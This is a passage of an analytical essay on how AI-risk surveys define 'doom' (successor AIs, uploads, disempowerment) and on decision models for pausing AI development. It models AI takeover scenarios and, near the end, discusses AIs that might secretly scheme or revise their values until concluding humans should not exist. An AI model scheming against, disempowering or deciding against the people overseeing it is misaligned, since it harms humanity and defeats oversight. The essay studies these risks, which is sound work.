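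We don't know how the traits are correlated, so Pressman's guesses give only a range for each combination. The chance that successors have all six could be anywhere from 29% to 80%, and the chance that they have none could be from zero to 10%. So even by his generous standard for value, his guesses don't show that the chance of a paperclipper is negligible.

Having all six traits might not be enough either. One reader pointed out that a group of conscious AIs could cooperate, avoid repeating themselves, keep learning, insist on making real paperclips instead of faking the count, and still want only paperclips. Barnett might say such a civilisation was valuable if its members enjoyed the work, but Pressman's cut to one third suggests he wants more than that. Another reader noted that successors could start out conscious and later get rid of consciousness if they didn't value it. Pressman's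 80% seems to describe AIs around the time they take over, but the value of the long-term future depends mostly on what they become afterwards.

His numbers can replace the equal split in the invented example, where violent replacement and valueless extinction each had a probability of 10%. If all such takeovers are either by valuable successors or by something worthless, the one-third figure changes those probabilities to about 7% and 13% respectively, which raises the most lenient p(doom) from 10% to 13%. With the 0.00004% figure, the most lenient p(doom) would fall almost to zero.

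When Pressman weighs a takeover against other disasters in a thought experiment, he values a future under successors with human-like temperaments at 0.7 of a human one, compared with 0.3 in the table. With that value and the one-third figure, the expected loss is about 27% instead of 29%. The change is small because his value for good successors is higher than the table's, but he also expects fewer of them.

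## How surveys and forecasting questions draw the line

People who publish their own estimates often explain in the same essay what they mean by doom. A survey usually provides only the wording of the question, so that wording determines which outcomes count. Where it is vague, each respondent has to decide how to classify the unclear cases, and nobody else sees what they decided.

One way to test a question is to imagine a respondent who is certain that the 2150 world is coming, where uploads are in charge and a minority lives comfortably but without power. If she could reasonably answer either 0% or 100%, the question partly measures her values.

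### "Similarly permanent and severe"

The most widely quoted figures come from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of that year's questions were identical to earlier ones, so results can be compared across years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. Some estimated the chance that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others answered a version limited to the next 100 years, or one about extinction or disempowerment resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

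The version about control should have produced lower answers than the general one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Instead, its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

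The doubling is less dramatic than it looks. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so if two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The answers also vary a lot. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so half the researchers answered either at most 1% or at least 25%. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its sample from venues where those companies publish less than they used to.

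A respondent certain that the 2150 world would come about would first have to decide whether uploads belong to "the human species". If she thinks they do, she should answer close to 0%. If not, she has to decide whether a safe and comfortable minority has suffered something as severe as extinction. She could reasonably say that it has, because its loss of power is permanent, or that it hasn't, because its members are alive and well.

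If everybody uploads, the case is less ambiguous, because humans are literally extinct. A respondent who answered 0% would have to be using "human" to mean a kind of mind rather than a kind of animal.

Most respondents probably never considered uploads, in which case the ambiguity has little effect on the published figures. But small differences in wording can have large effects. In the latest round, the median respondent expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but didn't expect an even chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. The researchers couldn't fully explain why the answers to two such similar questions differed by 56 years.

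### Other people who answered a similar question

Several other surveys have used the AI Impacts wording or something close to it. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the question for their audience, whose median answer fell between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists possible reasons why this was higher than the 5% in 2023. The audience had chosen to come, more than two years had passed, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". These reasons are more plausible than the audience having an unusually broad definition of doom.

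In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. That wording no longer requires the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. Someone who didn't count uploads as human would have to include a world like that of 2150 in her estimate, even if she thought the minority had no grounds for complaint.

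The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control over the future before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others called the evidence very weak or declined to guess. The deadline matters as much as the definition, because a merger that took a century would have barely begun by 2050. Even someone who regarded such a merger as doom would have to leave most of it out of their estimate.

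*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the latest human median but does not independently support it, because the models had probably been trained on text that included the published polls.

### Counting people

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has used definitions that leave respondents less to interpret. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and experts on particular risks debated the risks and revised their forecasts over several months. The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as at least 10% of people dying within a five-year period.

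IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's figure for extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the experts' median, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4%, so a single figure for the tournament hides a large disagreement between people answering the same question.

The 2150 world has far more than 5,000 biological people in it, so it isn't extinction by this standard. Whether it involves a catastrophe depends on how fast people uploaded and whether uploading kills them. Suppose nine billion of ten billion people upload at an even rate over a century, and officials record every upload as a death. That would be 450 million deaths in any five years, or 4.5% of the population, which is below the threshold. If the same nine billion uploaded within ten years, 45% of the population would die in five years. Someone who thinks uploading is fatal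 would find it strange that the same number of deaths counts as a catastrophe only if they happen quickly.

In spring 2026, the institute again asked about an AI-caused disaster that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This question depends very little on what people value, except that they can disagree about whether uploading is death.

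Surveys can also set a much lower threshold for harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the experts put its chance at 10% or higher for 18 of the 24 risks. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so a bad financial crash caused by trading software would qualify. A peaceful merger might qualify only if the losses included wages people lost along the way.

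### Metaculus and live birth

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about human extinction by 2100 counts a creature as human only if it is biological and either descends from people of around the year 2000 "via a chain of live births from mothers" or can have children with such people. The definition explicitly excludes AIs and emulated minds, so humanity would count as extinct if everyone had uploaded their minds.

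Dave, the patient whose surgeons replaced his brain with silicon, is harder to classify. He had a mother and still has a living body, so he probably counts as human under the Metaculus definition until that body dies. If he then continues to exist in a data centre, he no longer counts, even though he notices no change.

The definition allows much more biological change. A population whose members had edited their children's genes for a thousand generations would still count as human as long as mothers kept giving birth to them, even if they couldn't have children with us and cared about nothing we care about. An upload wouldn't count, even if she remembered her own wedding. This is a sensible way to make a question easy to resolve, but few people would say it captures what matters about humanity.

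Forecasts on this question have been low, at a few per cent or less. They are difficult to interpret because forecasters who correctly predicted extinction would not normally be alive to get credit for it. Universal uploading is an exception, since the forecasters could all still exist as uploads in 2100 when humanity was declared extinct.

### The thousand-year question

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their disagreement for about eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group's estimate changed much.

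They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, such as a population that stays below a million for a million years. If only biological people counted, and the unmodified minority of 2150 dwindled to a few hundred thousand and stayed there, a thriving world of uploads would count as a collapse.

The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including severe losses of wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at about 40%, and the sceptics at about 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted that AI would cause extinction or collapse within a lifetime but weren't confident that it would turn out well. Because the period and the outcomes changed together, we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Both changes make the question more relevant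 to gradual transformation, which may take centuries and needn't reduce the population.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), handles hard-to-define outcomes another way, by asking panellists to predict how the panel itself will later judge them. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI has most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this figure as an ordinary probability, then corrected the description after a critic objected.

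The share of panellists expected to choose rapid progress is easy to confuse with the probability of rapid progress. If every panellist were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77, the average answer would be 23%, but it would measure expected disagreement rather than the chance of rapid progress.

Suppose we asked today's experts what share of a panel in 2150 will say that the transition went well. Their answers would be especially misleading about merger. A panel made up mostly of uploads would probably approve of the process that produced them, so a sceptic could predict 95% approval and still think that the transition would be a disaster.

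### Questions about value

Some surveys ask directly how good the outcome will be. In surveys in 2016 and 2019, researchers considered a future in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability between five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) scores these impacts as 2 for extremely good (for example, people flourishing much more than before), 1 for good, 0 for neutral, −1 for bad and −2 for extremely bad (for example, extinction).

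The two readers from the start both gave the 2150 world 30% and violent replacement 10%. If they both call the remaining 60% extremely good, the reader who welcomes the 2150 world has an average score of 1.6, and the reader who thinks it extremely bad has an average of 0.4. Anyone looking at their answers could tell that the second reader was more pessimistic, but not that the two expected the same events.

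The examples also steer respondents. Someone like Shiller, who thinks a peaceful end to the human line could be very good, would find extinction already listed as extremely bad. Because the scale stops at −2, a painless extinction and a future full of torture could get the same score.

Yudkowsky set a more precise standard in his market "If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?" on Manifold, a prediction site that mostly uses play money. An okay outcome must achieve at least 20% of the best possible outcome's value, and people alive now must not die or suffer some other awful fate. The value doesn't have to belong to humans.

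A world of uploads passes if it is good enough and if people survive being uploaded. For an animalist, even a nearly perfect one fails the second condition. Because the threshold is 20%, a future with 25% of the achievable value would be okay, but it would also be an existential catastrophe because it would have lost most of its potential. Someone could therefore consistently give a 90% chance to an okay outcome and a 90% chance to an existential catastrophe.

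The market doesn't give a p(doom), because traders bet on the reason for an okay outcome, assuming there is one. A price of 30% on one reason doesn't show how likely an okay outcome is.

### Asking people what they mean by doom

An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom, a question the larger surveys leave out. The options ranged from mass suffering, through extinction and various kinds of AI takeover, to a world where everybody was much better off but inequality had grown.

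Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% didn't count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people estimated the chance of AI causing mass loss of life, with a median of 15%. The organiser also reported medians of 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life and for doom overall, though only five to seven people answered the later questions. Since mass loss of life and disempowerment without it don't overlap, someone who gave each a 15% chance would have a p(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending on whether she counted disempowerment as doom.

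This is the most direct evidence available of how much the definition matters, but it is very weak evidence of what people in general think. The respondents chose to take part and came mostly from one community. Even in a random sample, 17 out of 21 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 60% to 92%. Some respondents may have had unusual reasons for their answers. One commenter counted a bloodless AI takeover as doom, even if human welfare rose quickly, because the AI would stop people from settling space.

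None of the poll's options involved people merging with machines, so it can't show whether respondents would have accepted the 2150 world. A single scale from worst to mildest may not work for merger anyway. Someone who thinks uploading kills people would put universal uploading next to extinction, while someone who thinks people survive it might leave it off the scale. The organiser also asked people to treat disempowerment followed by extinction as extinction, so a population that peacefully dwindled away would count the same as one that was massacred.

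Polls of the general public are vaguer still. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). "Destroy humanity" could include turning everyone into machines, and a moderate risk could mean 5% or 40%.

### What can be compared

The table shows how the main questions would classify the 2150 world and a variant in which everybody has uploaded, ignoring the deadlines.

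| Question | The 2150 world | Everybody has uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: extinction or similar disempowerment | Depends on whether uploads are human and how bad the minority's position is | Extinction, unless "human" includes uploads |
| 2022 tournament: fewer than 5,000 people | Not extinction | Extinction, if only biological people count |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | Catastrophe only if uploading kills people and happens fast | Catastrophe only if uploading kills people and happens fast |
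| Metaculus: no humans left | Not extinction | Extinction |
| Manifold: an okay outcome | Okay if people survive uploading and the future is good enough | Okay if people survive uploading and the future is good enough |
| Forum poll: mildest scenario that counts as doom | No matching option | No matching option |

Comparisons are safest when similar groups answer the same question. AI researchers in 2024 gave somewhat higher probabilities than AI researchers in 2023, and in the 2022 tournament the experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Definitions also limit which answers are consistent: a person's probability of extinction can't be higher than their probability of "extinction or disempowerment" over the same period.

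But subtracting the tournament experts' 3% for extinction from the AI researchers' 10% for extinction or disempowerment doesn't give a valid estimate for disempowerment. The two groups contained different people, who answered at different times, and only the tournament had a deadline of 2100. Lists of famous people's p(doom)s are even harder to use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says that the term means different things to different speakers, but still lists their numbers side by side.

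### A question that separates probability from value

A better survey would ask about events and values on separate pages. The first page would describe the world at a fixed date in terms that an observer could check, and respondents would divide 100% between the descriptions:

1. Unmodified humans have the final say in important decisions.
2. Uploads and people with largely artificial brains have the final say, and unmodified humans still exist.
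3. Uploads and people with largely artificial brains have the final say, and no unmodified humans are left.
4. Machines that aren't copies of anybody have the final say, and humans of some kind still exist.
5. Machines that aren't copies of anybody have the final say, and no humans of any kind are left.
6. Neither humans nor thinking machines are left.

For each of the second to fifth descriptions, respondents would also say how likely it is that the change involved killing or coercion.

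On the second page, respondents would rate how good each world would be if it happened, with 100 for the best future people could realistically reach, 0 for a dead planet and negative numbers for anything worse. They would rate peaceful and violent versions separately. For worlds run by uploads or machines, they would give one rating assuming those minds are conscious and another assuming they aren't, then say how likely they think consciousness is. Finally, they would say which worlds they call doom.

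Suppose a respondent gives the second world a 20% chance and expects it to come about peacefully. She rates it 80 if the uploads are conscious and 10 if they aren't, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that they are. Her overall rating is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, which is 41 points short of 100, so this world adds 20% × 41, or about 8 points, to her expected loss of value. If new research convinced her that uploads are conscious, that contribution would fall to 4 points. Her forecast would stay at 20%, and readers of the results could see that only her view on consciousness had changed.

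Publishing each person's answers would also let analysts combine one group's forecasts with another group's values. AI researchers may know more than most people about which of these worlds is likely, but they have no special authority on whether a world of uploads would be good. Analysts could combine the researchers' probabilities with ratings of how good each world would be, taken from the public or from philosophers who study personal identity.

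The survey would take longer to fill in, which is a drawback when only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded. People might also adjust their forecasts to suit their hopes, so half of them should rate the worlds before giving any probabilities. The ratings could be unstable too, since few people have thought about what a society of uploads would be like, and a one-line description tells them little. Asking a few hundred of them again a month later would show how stable the ratings are.

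## What a changed estimate implies for decisions

Suppose Shiller and Barnett persuade the second reader of the 2150 story to accept many kinds of successors to humanity, and she lowers her p(doom) from 40% to 10% without changing her forecasts of what will happen. Should she now be more willing to let companies build powerful AI quickly?

Barnett considered three moral perspectives and wrote that only one of them, which he doesn't find compelling, makes a significant delay for alignment look clearly beneficial. But a p(doom) estimate isn't enough to make a decision, because it leaves out the alternatives. Accepting a 10% chance of disaster would be a terrible decision if the only benefit were a better search engine, but it might be worthwhile to escape a 50% chance of nuclear war.

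### Pressman's two buttons

Pressman compares going ahead with AI to pausing it for 30 years, and imagines a button for each:

- The pause button carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people. The survivors have no easy access to fossil fuels, so they never rebuild industry, and humanity eventually dies out on Earth.
- The AI button carries a 10% chance that a successor species kills everyone and then settles the universe. Its future is worth 70% of the one humans would have had.

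He would press the AI button. If we treat permanent industrial collapse as a near-total loss, the formula for expected loss gives the same answer:

pause: 15% × 1 = 15%

AI: 10% × (1 − 0.7) = 3%

Collapse is a near-total loss if we measure outcomes in years of life. Pressman estimates that a population the size of the world's in 1600, surviving for a million years, would live about 6 × 10¹⁴ years in total. A civilisation that spread through the universe could live at least 10³⁴ years in total.

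The choice between these two buttons hardly depends on the 70%, which is a guess. If the successor's future were worthless, the AI button would have an expected loss of 10%, still less than the pause button's 15%. The two would be equal only if that future were worth −50%, with far more misery than happiness. Pressman says he would switch to the pause button if the AI were a paperclipper, but his own figures don't support the switch. A better reason to switch would be that a paperclipper might destroy alien civilisations, whereas a ruined Earth would not.

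A more serious problem is that there are only two buttons. Governments could pause for five years instead of thirty. If the risk of war is the same every year, a five-year pause has a 2.7% chance of ending in collapse. Suppose that safety research during those years halves the chance of a takeover, from 10% to 5%, and that powerful AI ends the danger of war once it arrives. The expected losses are then:

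| Worth of the successor's future | Go ahead now | Pause for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 4.1% |
| 35% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| 0% | 10% | 7.5% |

Here the decision depends on how much people value the successors' future. They should go ahead if they value that future at more than about 48% of ours, and pause if they value it at less. So if only the long-run future counts, accepting successors can be a good reason to be less cautious.

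### Giving more weight to the people who would die

The deaths themselves hardly affect these results, since eight billion people with 40 years left each would lose only about 3 × 10¹¹ years.

If only people now alive count, we should compare the average share of them that each choice would kill. For the original buttons this is 14.25% for the pause (15% × 95%) and 10% for AI, so the AI button is still better, though by much less. The five-year pause would kill about 7.4%, against 10% for going ahead, so the pause is now better even for someone who puts the successor's future at 70%. That 70% no longer affects the result, because what the successors do later makes no difference to the people they killed. The woman who lowered her p(doom) because she came to admire successors would therefore have no reason to change her mind about a pause.

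The ranking of the original buttons can also change if killing people violates their rights. In a takeover, the killer would be something the builders had made, whereas other people would have to start the nuclear war. Pressman agrees that deliberately causing a takeover would be an atrocity, but he treats the 10% as an unavoidable risk of building AI. Someone else might think that a company wrongs people by exposing them to that risk without asking. Pressing the pause button leads to about 1.4 times as many deaths on average, so anyone who counts only deaths, but thinks causing one is one and a half times as bad as failing to prevent one, should press it. A ban on imposing any risk at all would be too strict, since it would rule out driving, but the risk a driver imposes on others is far smaller than a 10% chance of killing everybody.

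### Not knowing what a successor is worth

Most people who have followed the arguments about successors will be unsure what to think. This is moral uncertainty, which can remain even when someone knows all the relevant facts. The simplest way to handle it is to average the possible values, weighted by how much one believes in each. Somebody who thinks it equally likely that a successor's future is worth 70% of ours and that it's worth nothing should value it at 35%:

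0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 0% = 35%

In the five-year example, she should support the pause, though someone certain of the 70% figure should oppose it. So being half convinced by the case for successors may not be enough to justify acting on it.

Averaging across moral theories works badly when they don't share a scale. A total utilitarian might say that successors could create a trillion times as much welfare as humans, while someone loyal to humanity has no comparable number, so the utilitarian's number would dominate the average. One alternative is a "moral parliament", in which each theory gets seats in proportion to how plausible it is and the members bargain. Members who care about people alive today might accept successors in the distant future in return for more safety this century.

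Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, but said more thought could move that estimate to 0% or above 90%. He would count an AI as a good successor only if he preferred handing it the world to taking a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and aligned AI is worth 100%, the successor's future has to be worth more than 90%. Pressman's successor fails this test, even though Pressman has good reason to prefer it to permanent collapse.

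### The case for waiting

A society that keeps humans in charge can usually hand over to machines later, but handing over to machines that feel nothing is probably irreversible, and there may be nobody left who would want to reverse it. Christiano would strongly prefer to build aligned AI even if he knew how to make an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because aligned AI keeps more options open.

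This argument should appeal even to people who favour successors. Take the earlier case of a successor civilisation that would be twice as good as a human one if its members were conscious and worthless if they weren't, and suppose there is a 60% chance that they would be. Handing over now has an expected value of 120% of a human future, so it looks better than keeping humans in charge. But if researchers could first find out whether the successors were conscious, humans could hand over only if the answer was yes:

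0.6 × 200% + 0.4 × 100% = 160%

Waiting for the answer is worth an extra 40 points. At Pressman's rate of war risk, the danger of collapse would cancel that gain after about 53 years of waiting.

The calculation assumes that research will give a reliable answer, which it can't yet do. Waiting without making progress on the question only adds danger. The calculation also assumes that humans stay in control in the meantime. If competition is already moving decisions to machines, humans will gradually hand over control even if they choose to wait.

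### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who call for a pause tend to forget how dangerous ordinary life is. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist.

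His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. That startling figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so later versions of the model give extra years less weight when someone already has many. This makes longer delays worthwhile, but not by a great deal.

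The choice is more often about when to launch than whether to. If safety work steadily reduces the risk, the best delay in Bostrom's basic timing model is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a 50% risk today, the formula gives:

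- no delay if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little;
- about nine years if it falls by 10% a year;
- about four years if it falls by 50% a year, because the work is soon done.

This model does not include the value of a successor's future, so someone who adopts it would not become less cautious by coming to value successors. She might become less cautious if she decided that people survive being uploaded, because uploading would then be another way to live longer.

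Ordinary deaths can also reverse the result for the five-year pause. About 310 million people, nearly 4% of everyone alive, would die during those years. If AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, adding them to the 7.4% would make the pause deadlier than going ahead at 10%. The pause would still lead to fewer deaths unless AI could prevent more than about two-thirds of them.

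Bostrom argues that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They should reach the capability quickly but then be ready to pause before using it widely, so he doesn't conclude that everyone should race. Researchers would learn most during that last stage because they could study the actual system. He expects the best pause would often last months or a few years. Tests would help if the people in charge were willing to let a bad result stop a launch.

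Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could drive work underground or into the military, or let faster computers accumulate so that progress is explosive when it resumes. A temporary pause might also never end. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so Haggstrom's opposition shows how much the conclusion depends on the size of the risk and on whether people care only about their own survival. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse this way of counting as the whole of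 ethics, though it might deserve a place in a moral parliament.

### How much risk is acceptable

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder asks how much risk humanity as a whole should accept if it cares about its long-term future. Under the model, humanity should keep improving safety as long as another year of work raises the chance of success by more than the year's other dangers lower it. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept.

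We can put Pressman's war risk, about 0.54% a year, into that rule and assume that safety work cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth each year. If a takeover would be a total loss, the time to launch is when its probability has fallen to about 5%. If the successor's future would be worth 70% of ours, that threshold rises to about 16%, because only 30% of the value is at stake. So a more favourable view of successors can triple the acceptable risk of takeover and, if takeovers kill everyone, the chance that everyone alive is killed.

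Binder warns that people who mainly value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles, and that spreading safety techniques could therefore sometimes increase the danger. A company that wouldn't launch at a 50% risk might launch if those techniques lowered the risk to 20%.

Few people have said publicly what risk they would accept. In the Effective Altruism Forum poll on the meaning of doom, only five to seven people gave the lowest p(doom) at which developing human-level AI would be unacceptable, and their median answer was 1%. If doom means that everyone dies, a 1% chance amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. One commenter thought it monstrous to accept even a million.

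Another participant put the limit at 80%. Most of what he counted as doom was disempowerment without much cruelty, and he expected AI to help with poverty and ageing even if humans lost control. He also wanted a pause at human-level AI to reduce the risk. His answer may therefore differ from the median partly because participants meant different things by doom.

A limit on acceptable risk only makes sense with the definition of doom used to set it. Suppose the woman whose p(doom) fell from 40% to 10% had said she would oppose AI development above 20%. If she keeps that limit, she now has to support AI development. But she chose 20% when three-quarters of her p(doom) came from futures she has since come to accept. The remaining futures are much worse on average, so she should set a lower limit.

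Her reason for reclassifying those futures also matters. If she used to think they were worthless and now values them at 80% of a human future, her expected loss has fallen and the case for caution is weaker. If she has stopped calling them doom but values them the same as before, the case for caution is just as strong.

### Surviving and flourishing

A future can avoid every kind of doom and still be disappointing. The "Better Futures" essays from the research organisation Forethought argue that this possibility deserves about as much attention as catastrophe. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future, from Flourishing, how good the future will be if we do. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) multiplies the two to estimate the expected value of the future.

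In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving future is 10% as good as the best feasible one. These figures are close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

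On these figures, accepting successors changes expected loss very little. Suppose half of the 20% chance of catastrophe consists of successors whose future is 70% as good as ours, and so 7% as good as the best one. Someone who accepted them would halve her p(doom) from 20% to 10%, but her expected loss would fall only from 92% to 91.3%. She would have much more to gain from asking how either humans or successors could do better.

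This result depends mostly on the 10% figure. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a low figure by arguing that a great future is a narrow target that even a rich civilisation could miss. If they are wrong and a surviving future would be 90% as good as possible, removing the risk of catastrophe would add 18 points, while perfecting the future would add only 8. MacAskill thinks improving a good future is probably harder than preventing a disaster, and considers this the strongest objection to his view.

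He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia" than choose an ideal society now. In viatopia, society can steer itself towards a very good future without knowing in advance what that future is. It would probably have little existential risk, many moral views and many options still open. Voluntary merger could be compatible with this if people could reverse it and those who declined kept some influence. The 2150 world does badly by this standard because its unmodified minority has permanently lost its influence.

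### Whether good successors and safe AI take the same work

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander concludes that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. If he is right, people who disagree about successors can still agree on what researchers should do today.

We can check this against a recent proposal for handing over power. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than human decision-makers, and that humans should eventually let them make most important decisions. Before that, humans should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, and the AIs should have stable preferences and a record of good decisions in less important jobs, such as running a company. Humans should then make the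 most important decisions in consultation with the AIs for a period before handing them over.

Someone who wants to keep humans in charge forever would want nearly all of this too. Researchers who can't tell what an AI is aiming at can't trust it to serve humans or judge whether it would be a good successor. So Alexander's claim holds up well for work on detecting deception, testing AI systems and controlling what values they acquire.

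It holds up less well for consciousness. An AI that feels nothing could be safe and still be worthless as humanity's replacement, and conscious, happy AIs might be willing to kill us. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't list consciousness among the conditions for handing over decisions. Leaving it out makes sense if the AIs will act as trustees for other minds, but not if they will be the only minds left.

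The two aims can also conflict. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to revise their values when they meet better moral arguments, since values fixed today might contain terrible mistakes. A developer who wants a dependable assistant has reason to prevent this, because an AI that can reason its way to better values might also conclude that humans should no longer exist. Developers could keep an AI's values steady while humans are still checking its judgement, and allow more revision as its record improves, but they would have to decide how much freedom to give it before they could be sure what it would conclude.
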